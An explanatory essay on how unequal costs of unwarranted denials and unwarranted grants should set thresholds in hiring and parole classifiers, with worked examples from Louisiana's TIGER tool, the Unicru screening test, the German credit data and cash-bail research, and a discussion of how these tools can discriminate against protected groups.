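# Unequal error costs in hiring and parole classifiers, and their effect on protected groups

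## The two errors a hiring or parole classifier can make

A classifier is a rule for sorting cases into classes. A computer usually fits the rule to past records. Employers use classifiers to choose which job applicants to interview, and prison systems use them to sort prisoners by their risk of reoffending. The rule converts recorded facts about a person (the features) into a number (the score) and compares it with a cut-off (the threshold). Only people on one side of the threshold remain under consideration for a job or for parole.

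No score perfectly separates people who will succeed from people who will fail, so an employer or parole board that relies on one will refuse some people who would have done well and accept some who will not. These two errors harm different people, and rarely to the same degree, but a classifier built to maximize accuracy weights them equally.

### From record to decision

*Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied a national retail chain as its 1,363 stores switched to computer screening for shop-floor jobs. Applicants gave a work history at a kiosk and spent about 20 minutes on a 100-item personality test. The test vendor, Unicru, turned the answers into a percentile rank and sent it to the store manager with a color: red for the lowest quarter, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. The firm strongly discouraged managers from hiring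 applicants rated red, and fewer than 1% of hires came from that group. An applicant at the 24th percentile was therefore almost certain to be rejected, while one at the 26th, with nearly the same answers, could still compete for jobs that went to about one applicant in 11.

ProPublica reported in April 2025 that Louisiana prison officials had told Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, that he could no longer have a parole hearing. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug crimes, and the state's risk tool, TIGER, had rated him at moderate risk of reoffending. TIGER relies mostly on facts that prisoners cannot change, such as past crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations. It does not account for anything they have done in prison to reform themselves. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) makes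 a "low-risk level designation" a condition of parole. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating.

Alexander is still in prison, so nobody can know whether he would have stayed out of trouble, but some people with his rating do. Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score and a similar criminal record. The board paroled him after a hearing in 2021, which he would not have had under the 2024 law. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated the terms of his release.

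There are four possible results:

| Decision | What the person does, or would have done | Result | Statistical name if "positive" means "will fail" | Statistical name if "positive" means "will succeed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Succeeds | Warranted grant | True negative | True positive |
| Grant | Fails | Unwarranted grant | False negative | False positive |
| Deny | Would have succeeded | Unwarranted denial | False positive | False negative |
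| Deny | Would have failed | Warranted denial | True positive | True negative |

An unwarranted denial means refusing a job or parole to someone who would have succeeded, and an unwarranted grant means hiring or releasing someone who then fails.

### Why "false positive" is a poor name

Statisticians call the class they are looking for "positive", whether or not belonging to it is good for the person. People who build crime-prediction tools are looking for future offenders, so wrongly denying someone parole is a false positive. People who build hiring tests are usually looking for good workers, so the same kind of mistake, wrongly rejecting an applicant, is a false negative.

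The meaning of "positive" can change within a single article. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019), a guide for working data scientists on discrimination, gives "not hiring someone" as an example of a false positive when explaining why the costs of errors matter. Later, in a discussion of hiring tests from Kronos, the company that acquired Unicru, it uses "positive" to mean hireable, so a good candidate whom an employer overlooks is a false negative.

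Even under a single convention, which error does the harm also depends on what officials do with the score. In a justice setting, according to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020), a false positive can mean intervening too much in someone's life, and a false negative can mean failing to step in before that person hurts somebody. But *Case Study* (2020) describes a program that uses recidivism scores to offer people social services. There, a false positive wastes some staff effort, while a false negative harms the person wrongly left off the list. TIGER has moved from the second kind of use to the first. One of its creators told ProPublica that the aim was to flood the highest-risk prisoners with counseling and job training. A prisoner whose risk was overrated used to get some classes he did not need, but he can now lose a parole hearing. The term "unwarranted denial" is clearer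 because it names what happened to the person.

### Base rates, calibration and error rates

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. It can vary a good deal from group to group. In Louisiana, 22.2% of people released on parole reoffended within five years, against 40.3% of those who served their full sentences, according to corrections department figures that ProPublica cites. (The parole board had chosen the parolees, so the gap does not prove that parole lowers anyone's risk.)

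A score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, so that about 20% of people scored at 20% fail. Calibration does not identify which people will fail. Suppose 100 prisoners each have a calibrated 40% risk of reoffending. If a parole board refuses them all, it makes about 60 unwarranted denials, and if it releases them all, it makes about 40 unwarranted grants. Unicru's percentile ranks an applicant against other applicants, so it does not give the probability that the applicant will succeed in the job.

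A classifier has two error rates, one for people who would succeed and one for people who would fail. Each is the share of that group the classifier gets wrong, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors are split between the groups. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article from the university where TIGER's developers taught, puts the tool's accuracy at 80% or more and the share of released prisoners who return to prison within five years at 42%. At that rate, 420 of 1,000 prisoners would return and 580 would not. If accuracy means the share of people classified correctly, a tool that is 80% accurate gets 200 of them wrong. If all 200 errors are unwarranted denials, the state keeps in prison 34% of the people who would have stayed out. If all 200 are unwarranted grants, the state wrongly denies nobody but releases 48% of the people who will return.

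Error rates can also differ between groups that face the same threshold. *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an example with twelve invented job applicants, in which everyone who scores 0.5 or above is hired. The rule turns away two of the five men labelled "hire" (40%) and two of the three women with that label (67%). Among applicants labelled "reject", it hires half of the men and half of the women.

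### Protected classes and the two kinds of discrimination

The law forbids discrimination against protected classes, which are groups defined by traits such as sex, race, age and disability. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, or using a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected class without adequate justification. In d'Alessandro and colleagues' examples, refusing someone a loan for being African American is disparate treatment, and refusing loans by zip code is a classic case of disparate impact.

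Disparate treatment by a classifier is fairly easy to detect. An auditor enters the same record twice, changing only the protected trait, and checks whether the decision changes. Makhlouf and colleagues' invented data include such a pair, a woman and a man who are both 26 and married, with the same education and experience. He scores 0.5 and gets the job, while she scores 0.1 and does not. To detect disparate impact, the auditor compares results across whole groups. In this example the rule selects 57% of the men and 40% of the women, and the auditor then has to work out whether legitimate differences explain the gap.

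Employers mostly keep protected traits out of their models, so disparate impact is the more likely problem in hiring. In the Kronos case, d'Alessandro and colleagues worry that answers to personality questions may reveal an applicant's mental illness. O'Neil's example, which 99% Invisible retells, is Kyle Behm, who had taken time off college for mental health treatment. He took a personality test for a part-time job at a supermarket chain and did not get an interview. The article also calls personality a poor predictor of productivity at work. That may be too sweeping, since Autor and Scarborough found that workers stayed 10 to 12% longer after their retailer introduced its test.

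The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact as a ground for liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress added it to Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991, according to JD Supra's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025*. In 2025, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) decided to drop its disparate impact investigations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that a proposal to withdraw the agency's decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House. The statute has not changed. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, the law firm Ogletree noted in July 2026.

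### Equal costs as a cause of discrimination

D'Alessandro and colleagues write that discrimination is "usually enforced when a protected class received an unwarranted negative action", and they give hiring and parole as examples. They conclude that where such an error can do serious harm, the people who build the classifier should take the difference in costs into account. Their implicit reasoning is that a training procedure that assigns the same penalty to both errors will accept one more unwarranted denial whenever that avoids one unwarranted grant, however much worse the denial is. If the extra denials fall on a protected class, the result is unintended discrimination.

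They count this failure as one of many ways in which a classifier comes to discriminate:

| Where the fault lies | Causes listed by d'Alessandro and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Target variable (what the classifier learns to predict) | Very different events under one label; a stand-in for the event of interest; a subjective definition |
| Features | Protected traits without control variables; other features that act as proxies for protected traits |
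| Loss function (the penalty for mistakes in training) | No penalty for discrimination; no difference in cost between the two errors |
| Data | Discrimination already in the records; too few or too many cases from a protected class; groups too small to learn from |
| Process | No audit of the data or of the finished classifier; poor feedback on results; no deference to human experts |

Most of these faults are hard to fix without better data or a better definition of success. But a developer who knows the costs of each error can account for unequal costs using existing data.

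The article offers case studies rather than experiments, so it does not show how much discrimination comes from this cause. Its reasoning also has a gap, because a higher penalty for unwarranted denials should make them rarer overall but need not bring the rates of two groups closer together. According to a footnote, the logic applies to all classification systems, whether or not they discriminate. This seems right, and it makes the case for unequal costs a general one about good decisions, with discrimination as an especially serious instance. For methods, the article refers readers to Charles Elkan, who derived the threshold from the costs, and to Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett, who worked out how to compare classifiers when the costs are uncertain.

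### Success is a recorded label

In practice, "success" is an entry in a database, and an error is a prediction that doesn't match that entry. So far we have treated success as a plain fact about a person.

In a hiring example, d'Alessandro and colleagues count an applicant as a success if the firm offered them the job and they stayed at least two years. This definition counts someone who never got an offer as a failure, like someone who quit within a week. The two-year threshold is also a choice, and most hires at the retailer that Autor and Scarborough studied would have missed it, since half of all workers there left within 99 days. Length of stay may not reflect ability either, since a workplace that is more pleasant for men than for women will keep men longer.

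Sometimes the label is just an earlier human decision. Makhlouf and colleagues recount that St. George's Hospital Medical School built an automated screen for applicants from the records of its past manual screening. The human screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which non-native speakers of English make more often, and the system came to associate race and birthplace with rejection. A screen that copied every old decision would have had no errors when measured against those records.

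Nobody observes offending directly, so developers of parole classifiers use rearrest, reconviction or reincarceration in its place. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the resulting distortion "target variable bias" when it differs by race. LSU reports a recidivism rate that counts returns to prison within five years, so a parolee sent back for breaking curfew would count the same as one who committed a robbery.

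Policing can also distort the label. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people released in each of two neighborhoods reoffend, and that police arrest 30 of the 40 in one neighborhood and 20 in the other. The records then show base rates of 30% and 20%. A score that uses the neighborhood will rate people from the heavily policed one as riskier. They are more likely to be arrested, but they reoffend at the same rate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes this confusion of arrest with crime. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that such a score can be well calibrated for rearrest but badly calibrated for reoffending. An audit based on the same records will also be wrong, because it counts reoffenders who escaped arrest as successes and correct predictions that they would reoffend as errors.

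Using only arrests for violent crime, which police are thought to record more evenly, is a common but limited remedy. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the chance of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the offender's race, among other factors. Violent rearrests are also rare, so designers have to choose between a more meaningful label with little data and a less meaningful one with plenty.

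To limit the damage from using stand-ins for actual crime, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether a finding holds for several stand-ins, such as rearrest and failure to appear in court, and under different assumptions about how each relates to actual crime. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing whether a recidivism model predicts something it should not be measuring, such as being under 25, better than it predicts rearrest.

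## How unequal costs set the point of denial

A parole board that has defined success and has a calibrated score still has to choose a threshold. In cost-sensitive classification, the branch of machine learning that treats some errors as worse than others, a designer first assigns a cost to each possible result and then calculates the threshold from those costs.

### The cost matrix

The usual starting point is Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. A cost matrix is a table with a row for each decision and a column for each true outcome. Each entry is the cost of making that decision about a person with that outcome. In the simplest parole matrix, correct decisions cost nothing:

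| | Would succeed | Would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | D (unwarranted denial) | 0 |
| Grant | 0 | G (unwarranted grant) |

Costs need not be money. Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness.

Under the expected-cost rule, the board multiplies each entry in a decision's row by the probability of that outcome, adds the results, and chooses the decision with the lower total. It can be right to act on the less likely outcome, as when a bank blocks a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

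Elkan's two "reasonableness" conditions require every error to cost more than the correct decision about the same person. Denying parole to someone who would succeed must cost more than releasing them, and releasing someone who would fail must cost more than keeping them in prison. If only one condition fails, the score no longer affects the lowest-cost decision, which is to deny everyone if the first condition fails and to release everyone if the second does.

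People can hold views that break these conditions. In *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, a study of criminal trials, DeKay (1996) notes that acquittal may be the better result even for a guilty defendant if the penalty is too severe. Likewise, a parole board member who thinks five more years in prison is worse than the petty theft it would prevent should vote for release, however likely the theft is.

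### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a prisoner will fail if released. A denial costs D only if the prisoner would have succeeded, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. A grant costs G only if the prisoner fails, so its expected cost is pG. The board should deny parole when

(1 − p)D ≤ pG

Multiplying out the left side gives D − pD ≤ pG. Adding pD to both sides gives D ≤ p(D + G), and dividing by D + G gives the threshold:

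p ≥ D / (D + G)

If the two sides are exactly equal, either decision will do.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that the threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. Costs of 1 and 10 give the same threshold as costs of 100 and 1,000. Equal costs give a threshold of 50%, which, according to Elkan, standard learning algorithms use implicitly.

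A parole board that considers a missed offence ten times as bad as an unwarranted denial has D = 1 and G = 10, so it denies parole at a risk of 1/11 (9.1%) or higher. A board that considers the unwarranted denial ten times as bad has D = 10 and G = 1, and denies parole only at 10/11 (90.9%) or higher. Even if the two boards used the same score and agreed about every prisoner's risk, they would reach different decisions about everyone whose risk fell between those two figures.

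If 100 prisoners each have a 12% risk of reoffending, about 12 would reoffend if released and about 88 would not. The first board assigns a cost of 10 to each missed offence and 1 to each unwarranted denial. It denies parole to all 100, because denial has an expected cost of 88 and release 120. The second board reverses these weights and releases all 100, because release has an expected cost of 12 and denial 880.

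The formula also shows how much worse a given threshold treats one error than the other. A board that denies parole to everyone whose risk is above 25% is acting as if an unwarranted grant were three times as bad as an unwarranted denial, whether or not anyone has stated that ratio. This works only for thresholds on a probability, so Unicru's percentile cut-offs do not show what ratio the retailer intended.

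Perello Nieto's course notes, *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*, point out that optimal decisions from this calculation require the true probabilities, while developers have only estimates. If the 100 prisoners with a score of 12% really had a 6% risk, the first board would still deny them all. By its own weights, that would cost 94, while releasing them would cost 60. Elkan also gives a formula for changing the mix of training examples to suit a chosen threshold, but he recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities.

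A single ratio also assumes that each error costs the same for everyone. In Elkan's example of a bank that checks card payments, some costs depend on the size of the payment. The bank loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount when it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20 because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest.

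Here correct decisions also have costs or benefits, so D and G are differences. D is the extra cost of refusing a legitimate payment instead of approving it, and G is the extra cost of approving a fraudulent payment instead of refusing it. For a $1,000 payment, D is $40 and G is $1,020, so the bank should refuse the payment if the chance of fraud is at least 3.8%. For a $20 payment, that threshold rises to about 34%. The stakes in parole vary at least as much. A prisoner with ten years left to serve loses far more by a denial than one with six months left, and a murder after release is far worse than a theft.

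### Why ten to one in costs is not ten to one in errors

A 10:1 cost ratio sets the threshold for denying parole, but it doesn't guarantee ten of the less serious errors for each more serious one. The table applies the first board's 9.1% threshold to three invented pools of 200 prisoners, all with perfectly calibrated scores.

| Risk of the 200 prisoners | Unwarranted denials | Unwarranted grants | Denials per grant |
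|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 5%, 100 at 12% | 88 | 5 | 17.6 |
| 100 at 5%, 100 at 50% | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 at 8%, 100 at 95% | 5 | 8 | 0.6 |

In each pool the board releases the lower-risk hundred and denies the rest. The costs are the same in every pool, but the ratio of errors ranges from almost 18:1 to less than 1:1. In the last pool the board makes more of the error that it considers ten times worse. The ratio in the second pool matches the 10:1 cost ratio only by coincidence.

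At the threshold, the cost ratio sets how many unwarranted denials the board will accept to prevent one unwarranted grant. Of 11 prisoners who each have a risk of exactly 1/11, on average one will fail and ten will succeed. Denying all of them therefore adds ten unwarranted denials and prevents one unwarranted grant, which is the highest ratio the board will accept. Denying prisoners with higher risks adds fewer unwarranted denials for each unwarranted grant prevented. The number of these prisoners depends on the base rate and on how well the score separates those who will fail from those who will succeed.

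Lawyers have the same difficulty with the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Many take it to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% certain of guilt, the same 10/11 threshold. DeKay showed that this standard need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The ratio depends on how accurate juries are and how many defendants are guilty, and it can take any value, including one with more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals.

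Pi, Parisi and Luppi, in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, are more hopeful about such maxims, treating judges' ratios as estimates from which courts can calculate a standard of proof. They urge courts to give jurors the resulting percentage. That percentage follows if the judges were comparing how bad the errors are, but not if they were describing how often each error should occur. DeKay thinks it is a mistake to want a particular ratio of errors at all, and the table supports him. A board that insisted on a 10:1 ratio in the third pool would have to deny parole to more people with an 8% risk, simply because the score had separated the prisoners so well.

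### The German credit matrix

Anyone who fills in a cost matrix has to decide what cost to assign to a refusal. The German credit data, a common test set for classifiers, describe 1,000 loan applicants by 20 variables and label each as a good or bad risk. The matrix published with the data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. To minimize expected cost, the bank should therefore refuse anyone with at least a 1/6 (16.7%) chance of default.

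Elkan argues that this matrix is wrong. When the bank refuses a loan, its cash flow is the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries in the "deny" row must be equal. The matrix uses a different baseline for each error, because the 5 is money the bank had and lost, while the 1 is profit it never made.

He checks this by comparing two groups of four customers. In the first group, the bank lends to one customer who defaults and one who repays, and refuses one who would have defaulted and one who would have repaid. Its assets change by −4. In the second group, it lends to four customers who all repay, and its assets change by +4. The changes in assets differ by 8, but the matrix gives the first group a cost of 6 and the second a cost of 0, a difference of only 6.

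This is a sound objection to the bookkeeping, but it leaves the bank's decisions untouched. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that adding a constant to a whole column never changes a decision, because the bank incurs that constant whichever way it decides. Subtracting 1 from the "would repay" column repairs the matrix:

| | Would repay: published | Would repay: repaired | Would default: both versions |
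|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant | 0 | −1 | 5 |

The "deny" entries are now equal, the profit appears as a negative cost of lending, and the threshold is still 1/6. The discrepancy in Elkan's check arises because the constant is counted once for each person who would repay, and his first group has two such people while his second has four. The published matrix would therefore mislead a bank comparing this year's applicants with last year's, but not one deciding whom to refuse this year.

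Penn State's statistics course *GCD.6* uses the same data with a matrix that meets Elkan's requirement. A repaid loan earns 35%, a default loses 100%, and a refusal costs the bank nothing. The course says it ignores opportunity losses, but the forgone 35% still affects the decision through the "grant" row. The threshold for denial is a default probability of 35/135, or 25.9%. An applicant with a 20% chance of default would get a loan under this matrix but not under the published one. This difference comes from the size of the numbers, since both matrices can have equal "deny" entries.

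Both also count only the bank's money. Penn State describes the aim as minimizing loss "from the bank's perspective". Suppose that an applicant who would have repaid loses 2 units when refused, because she needed a car to get to work, and a would-be defaulter loses nothing, because he would soon have lost the car anyway. The "deny" entries should then differ. In the loan example, D rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold rises from 16.7% to 37.5%. Elkan's own card example has unequal entries for refusal, since refusing an honest customer and refusing a thief have different consequences. His equality rule therefore depends on counting only the bank's cash flow, and it fails when other people's losses also count and those losses differ.

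A prisoner who is denied parole serves the same extra time whether or not he would have reoffended. If the cost of a denial is the imprisonment itself, the two "deny" entries are equal even with the prisoner's own loss included. A correct denial then has a cost too, which raises the threshold for denying parole. Suppose the extra term costs 4, whoever serves it, and a new offence costs 10. Denial always costs 4 and release costs 10p on average, where p is the probability of reoffending, so the board should deny parole when p reaches 40%. If it counted the extra term only for people who would not have reoffended, it would deny parole from 4/14, or 28.6%, and keep more people in prison.

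Many people would still say that it is worse to hold someone who would have done no harm than someone who would have robbed a shop. That may well be right, but the two prisoners' days in prison are identical, and the cases differ only in what each would have done if the board had released him.

### Losses that depend on the other decision

A standard loss depends only on the decision and its actual result, while a counterfactual loss also depends on what would have happened under a different decision. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, find that data can show which of two policies has the lower average counterfactual loss only if the loss is additive, meaning that it has a separate term for the outcome under each possible decision. (It may also include a term that doesn't depend on the decision, which cancels out when policies are compared.) A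 penalty that applies only to a particular combination of outcomes, such as "safe if released but dangerous if detained", generally breaks this condition.

They also proved that when there are only two decisions, every additive counterfactual loss ranks policies in the same order as some standard loss. An ordinary parole matrix is additive because it depends only on what the prisoner would do if released. The conversion uses the same subtraction that corrected the German credit matrix. A yes-or-no classifier can therefore account for the view that unwarranted denials are especially wrong with a larger D, without a new kind of decision rule.

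The matrix leaves out anything that happens after a denial. This hardly matters in hiring, since a rejected applicant cannot fail in the job. But most prisoners who are denied parole get out eventually, and the extra years in prison may make them more or less likely to reoffend. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, deal with this kind of problem in medicine. A treatment can save a patient, kill a patient or make no difference, and a doctor who follows "do no harm" considers killing a patient worse than failing to save one.

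Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply the idea to cash bail, which can lead to detention before trial. In their example, 1/6 of arrestees are rearrested if the judge releases them without bail and 1/7 if the judge imposes it. Out of 42 people, that is seven rearrests against six. They assume that the two outcomes are independent of each other and give preventing a rearrest half the weight of causing one:

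| What the arrestee would do | Effect of bail | People (of 42) | Value of bail for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested only if released | Prevents a rearrest | 6 | +0.5 |
| Rearrested only with bail | Causes a rearrest | 5 | −1 |
| Rearrested either way | None | 1 | 0 |
| Never rearrested | None | 30 | 0 |

Bail prevents six rearrests, worth 3, and causes five, worth −5. The judge should therefore release all 42, even though bail leads to fewer rearrests overall.

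The assumption of independence is the weak point, because nobody can observe the same arrestee both with and without bail. Even a perfect randomized experiment would reveal only the totals of seven and six. By the bounds that Ben-Michael and colleagues use, those totals are consistent with bail causing anywhere from zero to six rearrests and preventing one more than it causes. Imposing bail is worth +0.5 if it causes none and −2.5 if it causes six, so the same totals could justify either imposing it or not.

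Ben-Michael and colleagues respond with a worst-case rule. They consider every possibility that fits the data and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall against a comparison policy. The result depends heavily on the comparison. In the bail example, a judge who wants to be sure of doing no worse than releasing everyone should release, while one who wants to be sure of doing no worse than imposing bail on everyone should impose bail. Compared with the best policy an all-knowing judge could choose, release could fall short by up to 0.5 and bail by up to 2.5, so the judge should release. When the researchers applied their method to right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommended rules also varied substantially with the comparison and the weights. The method accounts for what the data cannot show, but courts could also dispute which comparison to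 use.

The problem disappears if the harsher decision never causes the bad outcome and there are only two possible outcomes, because Koch and Imai show that any counterfactual loss is then additive. An employer can safely assume that the harsher decision never causes the bad outcome. A parole board can assume this for offences outside prison during the extra term, but not for offences in the years afterwards.

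Some statisticians reject counterfactual losses altogether. Koch and colleagues discuss an objection from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who apply the same numbers to Russian roulette. A player who weighed outcomes like the judge in the bail example would choose a 1/6 chance of death over a 1/7 chance, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues reply that the weights are absurd for roulette but may be reasonable for bail, where a judge can think it worse for the state to cause harm through coercion than to fail to prevent it. Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud worry that such preferences can be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Koch and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the preferences cover all the potential outcomes, including those that never occur. It can happen if the preferences cover only actual results. The proof shows that a judge could hold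 these preferences consistently, but it does not show that a judge should hold them. The roulette example is a good reason to consider the setting when choosing weights.

Counterfactual losses are most useful when there are more than two options. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, release him under supervision or detain him. The judge regrets any decision harsher than necessary, so detaining someone is worse if supervision would have been enough. This loss is additive, so data can be used to rank policies by it, but in general no standard loss gives the same ranking. Under this loss, the choice between detention and release depends partly on how well supervision would have worked. A classifier that only flags people as high or low risk cannot account for that. A parole board that can order electronic monitoring or a halfway house faces a similar choice.

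All of these results require data that meet two demanding conditions. First, among people with the same recorded facts, past decisions must be unrelated to how each person would have behaved under each possible decision. A parole board may violate this condition if it responds to a prisoner's manner at a hearing, which no database records. Second, everyone must have had some chance of receiving each decision. Louisiana's 2024 law violates this condition by ruling out parole for prisoners with a moderate or high TIGER rating, so the state's new parole records will contain no evidence of how those prisoners would have behaved on release.

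## The argument for weighing the two errors unequally

A designer who knows the cost ratio can calculate the threshold, but the calculation cannot supply the ratio. The argument for choosing it deliberately, instead of accepting the 1:1 that standard training procedures assume, has three premises:

1. Every decision rule implies some cost ratio, and a rule built to maximize accuracy implies 1:1.
2. In hiring and parole, the two errors differ in size, in kind and in who suffers them.
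3. A rule should answer for the harm it does to everyone it affects, including people whose losses the decision-maker does not pay for.

If these premises are true, whoever adopts a rule should choose its cost ratio deliberately, and that ratio will rarely be 1:1. The argument doesn't settle which error should count more, so a civil liberties lawyer and a police chief could both accept it and choose opposite ratios.

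### Every threshold implies a ratio

*Use of Criminal Career Information in Criminal Justice Decision Making* (National Research Council, 1986) gives results for a seven-factor scale that Peter Greenwood developed at the Rand Corporation. Greenwood wanted to identify the robbers and burglars who committed crimes at the highest rates, so that courts could give them longer sentences. Under one policy he analyzed, a burglar who reached the scale's cut-off would serve eight years and any other burglar one year. Of the 886 prisoners in the data, 218 were high-rate offenders.

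| Lowest score that brings a long sentence | Prisoners who would get one | Needless long sentences | High-rate offenders missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 418 | 254 | 54 | 308 |
| 4 | 241 | 132 | 109 | 241 |
| 5 | 116 | 55 | 157 | 212 |
| 6 | 39 | 19 | 198 | 217 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 209 | 210 |

The most accurate cut-off is 7, at which a court would give ten people long sentences and make 210 errors. If the court ignored the scale and gave nobody a long sentence, it would make 218 errors. Maximizing accuracy would therefore leave the scale almost unused.

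Greenwood set the cut-off at 4. Compared with a cut-off of 5, this adds 77 needless long sentences and catches 48 more high-rate offenders. That is worthwhile only if missing such an offender is at least 1.6 times as bad as imposing a needless long sentence. A cut-off of 3 would add another 122 needless long sentences and catch another 55 offenders, so stopping at 4 makes sense only if a miss is at most 2.2 times as bad. The choice of 4 therefore implies that missing a high-rate offender is between 1.6 and 2.2 times as bad as imposing a needless long sentence.

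Bushway (2013), in *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*, similarly worked backwards to estimate the cost ratio that would justify using applicants' incarceration records in hiring.

A cut-off trades one error for the other at the implied ratio, even if the official who set it never had a ratio in mind and was only matching the number of prison beds. The people on the wrong side of the cut-off are no better off if nobody considered the ratio. But because officials may choose cut-offs this way, an implied ratio should not be read as a statement of anyone's values.

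The only real way to avoid this argument is to stop predicting. Moore (1986), in *Purblind Justice*, describes retributivists who think it wrong to punish anyone more because of a prediction, even a perfect one. If every prisoner left on a date fixed by his crime, there would be no threshold to set. The argument applies only once an employer or parole board has decided to use a score.

### Errors of different sizes

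The National Research Council's chapter rejects equal costs for most purposes, because the costs depend on the severity of the intervention and of the harm it might prevent. For example, the US Secret Service uses risk profiles to identify possible assassins before a president visits a town. Agents follow these people and may hold them for a few hours of questioning. A harmless person who is wrongly flagged loses an afternoon, but the president could die if agents miss an assassin. Under the burglary policy that Greenwood analyzed, someone wrongly flagged loses seven years of freedom, and failing to flag an offender leads to more burglaries.

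The harm from a bad hire also varies by job. A shop that hires an unreliable cashier has to train a replacement, but a bus company that hires an unsafe driver may put its passengers' lives at risk. The loss to a rejected applicant might be similar in both cases. The two errors would be equally harmful in any one of these settings only by coincidence, and they could not be equally harmful in all of them.

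The differences in kind are harder to deal with. An unwarranted denial of parole takes away liberty, while an unwarranted grant may lead to a broken jaw or a stolen car. Some people would say that these harms share no common scale, so any ratio between them is made up. That is a serious objection to precise ratios, but it doesn't support equal weights, since 1:1 is also a ratio. A person could also hold that liberty can never be traded for safety and that the state may never lock anyone up merely to prevent future crime. Stevenson and Mayson (2022) point out in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that thoughtful people hold this view, but that governments already detain people on those grounds and the US Supreme Court allows it.

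### Trading jail time against crime

Economists usually compare such harms by asking what people would pay to avoid them, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same burglary. Stevenson and Mayson, both law professors, devised a survey that leaves money out. They wanted to know how dangerous someone must be to justify jailing them before trial, while the law still presumes them innocent.

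Stevenson described the procedure in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast episode. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a crime victim. They then chose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime, such as a month in jail or a burglary. If they preferred the month, the researchers raised it to a year. After a few such choices, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The researchers repeated this for robbery and serious assault.

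All the questions were about the respondent's own life. Stevenson and Mayson had considered asking how a month in jail for "George" compares with a burglary for "Maria", but expected people to assume that George had done something to deserve jail.

The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. According to the two researchers' article in The Appeal, *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third said they or a loved one had been a crime victim. Both groups' medians were almost the same as the whole sample's.

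On these figures, holding someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents about one serious assault, ten robberies or thirty burglaries. No risk tool comes close to identifying people who would otherwise commit that much crime in a month. In validation data for COMPAS, a widely used tool, even people in the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. If a court held 200 of them for a month, it would prevent about five violent crimes. By the median answers, the detention would do as much harm as 200 serious assaults, or 40 times the harm it prevented.

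This calculation counts the month in jail as a cost for everyone held, including those who would have committed a crime, so the threshold for detention is a 100% chance of a serious assault. Someone who thinks that jailing a would-be attacker costs nothing would count only the unwarranted detentions. Since a month in jail and an assault are equally bad, the costs are then 1:1 and the threshold falls to 50%. The highest-risk group is far below both thresholds. It would still be below them if police caught only one violent offender in ten, which would make the true risk 25%.

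The comparison of harms doesn't have to be precise. Detaining someone with a 2.5% risk of committing a violent crime would be justified only if the crime were about 40 times as bad as a month in jail. People who disagree about whether it is one, three or ten times as bad would all decide against detention.

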